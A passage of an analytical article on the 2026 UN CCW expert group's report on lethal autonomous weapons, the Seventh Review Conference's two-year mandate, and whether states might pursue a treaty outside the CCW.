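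According to the German news site heise (in an article carried by HeadTopics as *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*), the report also leaves out software that selects targets for people to approve, such as the systems Israel used in Gaza. The text therefore doesn't cover a reviewer who accepts almost everything such a system recommends, even if she exercises very little judgement.

Before the group adopted its report on the final evening, the chair recorded how the group understood the characterisation of the weapons in paragraph 25, a United Nations transcript shows. A weapon counts if it *is capable of* performing the listed functions without human intervention, whatever its designers intended. A drone that crews normally fly by remote control would therefore count if it also has an autonomous mode. Defining a class of targets in advance is not enough alone to take a weapon outside the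 characterisation.

The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A missile that finds its own way to a tank formation that a commander picked therefore seems to fall outside the characterisation, whereas a Harpy, which looks for any radar of a certain type, falls inside it. The US directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in much the same way.

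This distinction is sensible, but it will be hard to apply when targets move. Suppose a commander designates "the vehicles in that valley" and more vehicles drive in before the weapon arrives. The weapon may then select among vehicles she never saw. The chair's explanation suggests that such a weapon should count, since the system would be deciding which objects to strike, but a government could argue that the group she designated includes any vehicle in the valley.

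In *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". That seems a reasonable question, since the definition needed a recorded explanation before anyone adopted it. Despite the losses it listed, Human Rights Watch welcomed the affirmation that control and judgement are necessary, and thought the report gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty.

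### The adopted report and Roff and Moyes's elements

Roff and Moyes wanted weapons to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the final report keeps less of this element than of their others. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That keeps part of the element, because nobody can understand the effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. But the final report gives engineers less guidance than the July draft on how reliable a weapon must be.

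The requirement that people *can* understand the weapon also falls short of what Roff and Moyes say about information. In their example of someone without control, an operator doesn't take in what is on her screen. An army could meet the adopted wording by issuing a clear manual, even if its operators never opened it. Training would reduce that danger. The chair's difficulty was real, because no government can guarantee what a soldier has understood, but a government can test her before giving her the weapon.

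The drafts were close to the briefing on timely action, since both allow either a person or an automatic mechanism to deactivate the weapon. During the final week, the ICRC pointed out that the word "can" already qualified this measure and the one on limiting effects. A user had to be able to stop the weapon but did not necessarily have to do so. Türkiye accepted the measure on mission parameters on the understanding that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a person has authorised, including to navigate and protect itself.

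Accountability is covered best, since the report includes measures on responsibility and the principle that responsibility stays with people has been in the texts since 2019. But as the bus case showed, people can remain responsible in principle when nobody has done anything a court could punish.

The drafts only partly meet Roff and Moyes's demand for control over each attack. The ICRC said that the draft included the idea of controlling effects in a specific attack, and Britain connected human judgement to Article 57, which applies to each attack. But the drafts did not limit the size of an attack. The December text came closest, listing the number of engagements among the things to restrict. That reference was gone by the final week, and Egypt, Ireland, Portugal and the ICRC asked for it back. Without it, governments have less reason to stop a weapon from striking repeatedly under a single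 order. The ICRC also acknowledged that the measures contain no thresholds for area or time. An army could still treat an eight-hour search as one attack and say that its commander controlled the effects because she had set the boundaries.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties, a majority that would have been enough in a forum that decides by majority vote. A year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will, only 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

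At the preparatory meeting, Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussions. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support, and China asked for a mutually acceptable one.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on a binding instrument. On the first day Russia held up proceedings by objecting to the agenda, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia's use of the consensus rule almost halted the conference's regular work, including its review of the existing protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to the heise report.

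The delegates reached a compromise at about 4.30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November. It gave the GGE two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and governments would decide at the end whether to make it legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland. The article gives the agreed word as "develop" rather than "elaborate", apparently because it relays a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Thöni expected the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

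"Elaborate" leaves a treaty possible, so the word is less of a defeat for the treaty's supporters than it sounds. The UN committee that produced the 2024 convention on cybercrime also had a mandate to "elaborate" it, though that mandate named a convention as the goal and this one does not. Under the 2023 mandate, the experts were to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are to work on the instrument itself. A government that wants only guidelines can take part in that work without conceding anything.

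The two-year limit is closer to the one year the ICRC had called for than to the five the United States wanted. Germany told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but would not rule out another mandate that could win consensus. It also said that the deadline at the end of 2028 was important to it. Germany's flexibility helps explain why the majority accepted so little. Many governments that want a treaty also want to keep talking with the countries that have the weapons.

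The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. She urged governments to start work the following Monday. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to talk about the issue for a fourteenth year. The ICRC regretted the decision and repeated its call for a treaty.

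News reports disagree about how many countries wanted a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that around 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon. The lower figure of 76 counts states that had said by September that they were ready to start negotiations. The higher figure of 130, which campaigners also use, includes states that have expressed support for some kind of binding instrument but don't necessarily want to start now. These numbers matter little because a single objection can block an agreement.

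### The General Assembly and a treaty made elsewhere

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and few states have opposed its resolutions on autonomous weapons. It adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that support had fallen, because committee votes and votes of the full Assembly are not directly comparable.

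These resolutions are not binding. They asked for reports and consultations, which a government can easily support without promising to join a treaty. But they show that the Assembly could start negotiations if enough governments wanted it to. SIPRI (2025) had said that states would have to decide at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing process, and in November they extended it.

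Campaigners have argued for replacing the CCW as the forum for talks since at least 2021, when Stop Killer Robots suggested that willing states could make an agreement first and then put pressure on the others. In August 2026 the group again set out procedures to follow if the CCW could not agree on a mandate. Two earlier treaties are good precedents. Governments dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside it in 1997. When the CCW failed to agree on a ban on cluster munitions, Norway and others organised separate talks that produced one in 2008.

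The convention's protocols bind only the states that choose to accept them, which strengthens the case for a separate treaty. If other states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States could decline to join. When they block a negotiation, they protect their own freedom to build the weapons, but they also prevent willing states from using the CCW to bind themselves. A separate treaty would remove that obstacle. It could also cover police forces, which a convention on armed conflict is poorly placed to do.

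Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and Britain regards the CCW as uniquely suited to the subject. Their best argument is that rules on autonomous weapons will protect few people if the armies most likely to use the weapons don't join, just as the United States, Russia and China have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. But a CCW protocol that those countries could block or ignore would have the same weakness, and armies may come to depend on the weapons during the wait for their agreement.

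Willing governments could pursue both routes at once, drafting a treaty elsewhere while the GGE works towards 2028. Opponents might then become more flexible in Geneva for fear of losing control of the text, or they might use the separate talks as an excuse to stop cooperating there. For now, governments such as Germany's seem to prefer to see what two more years of GGE talks produce.
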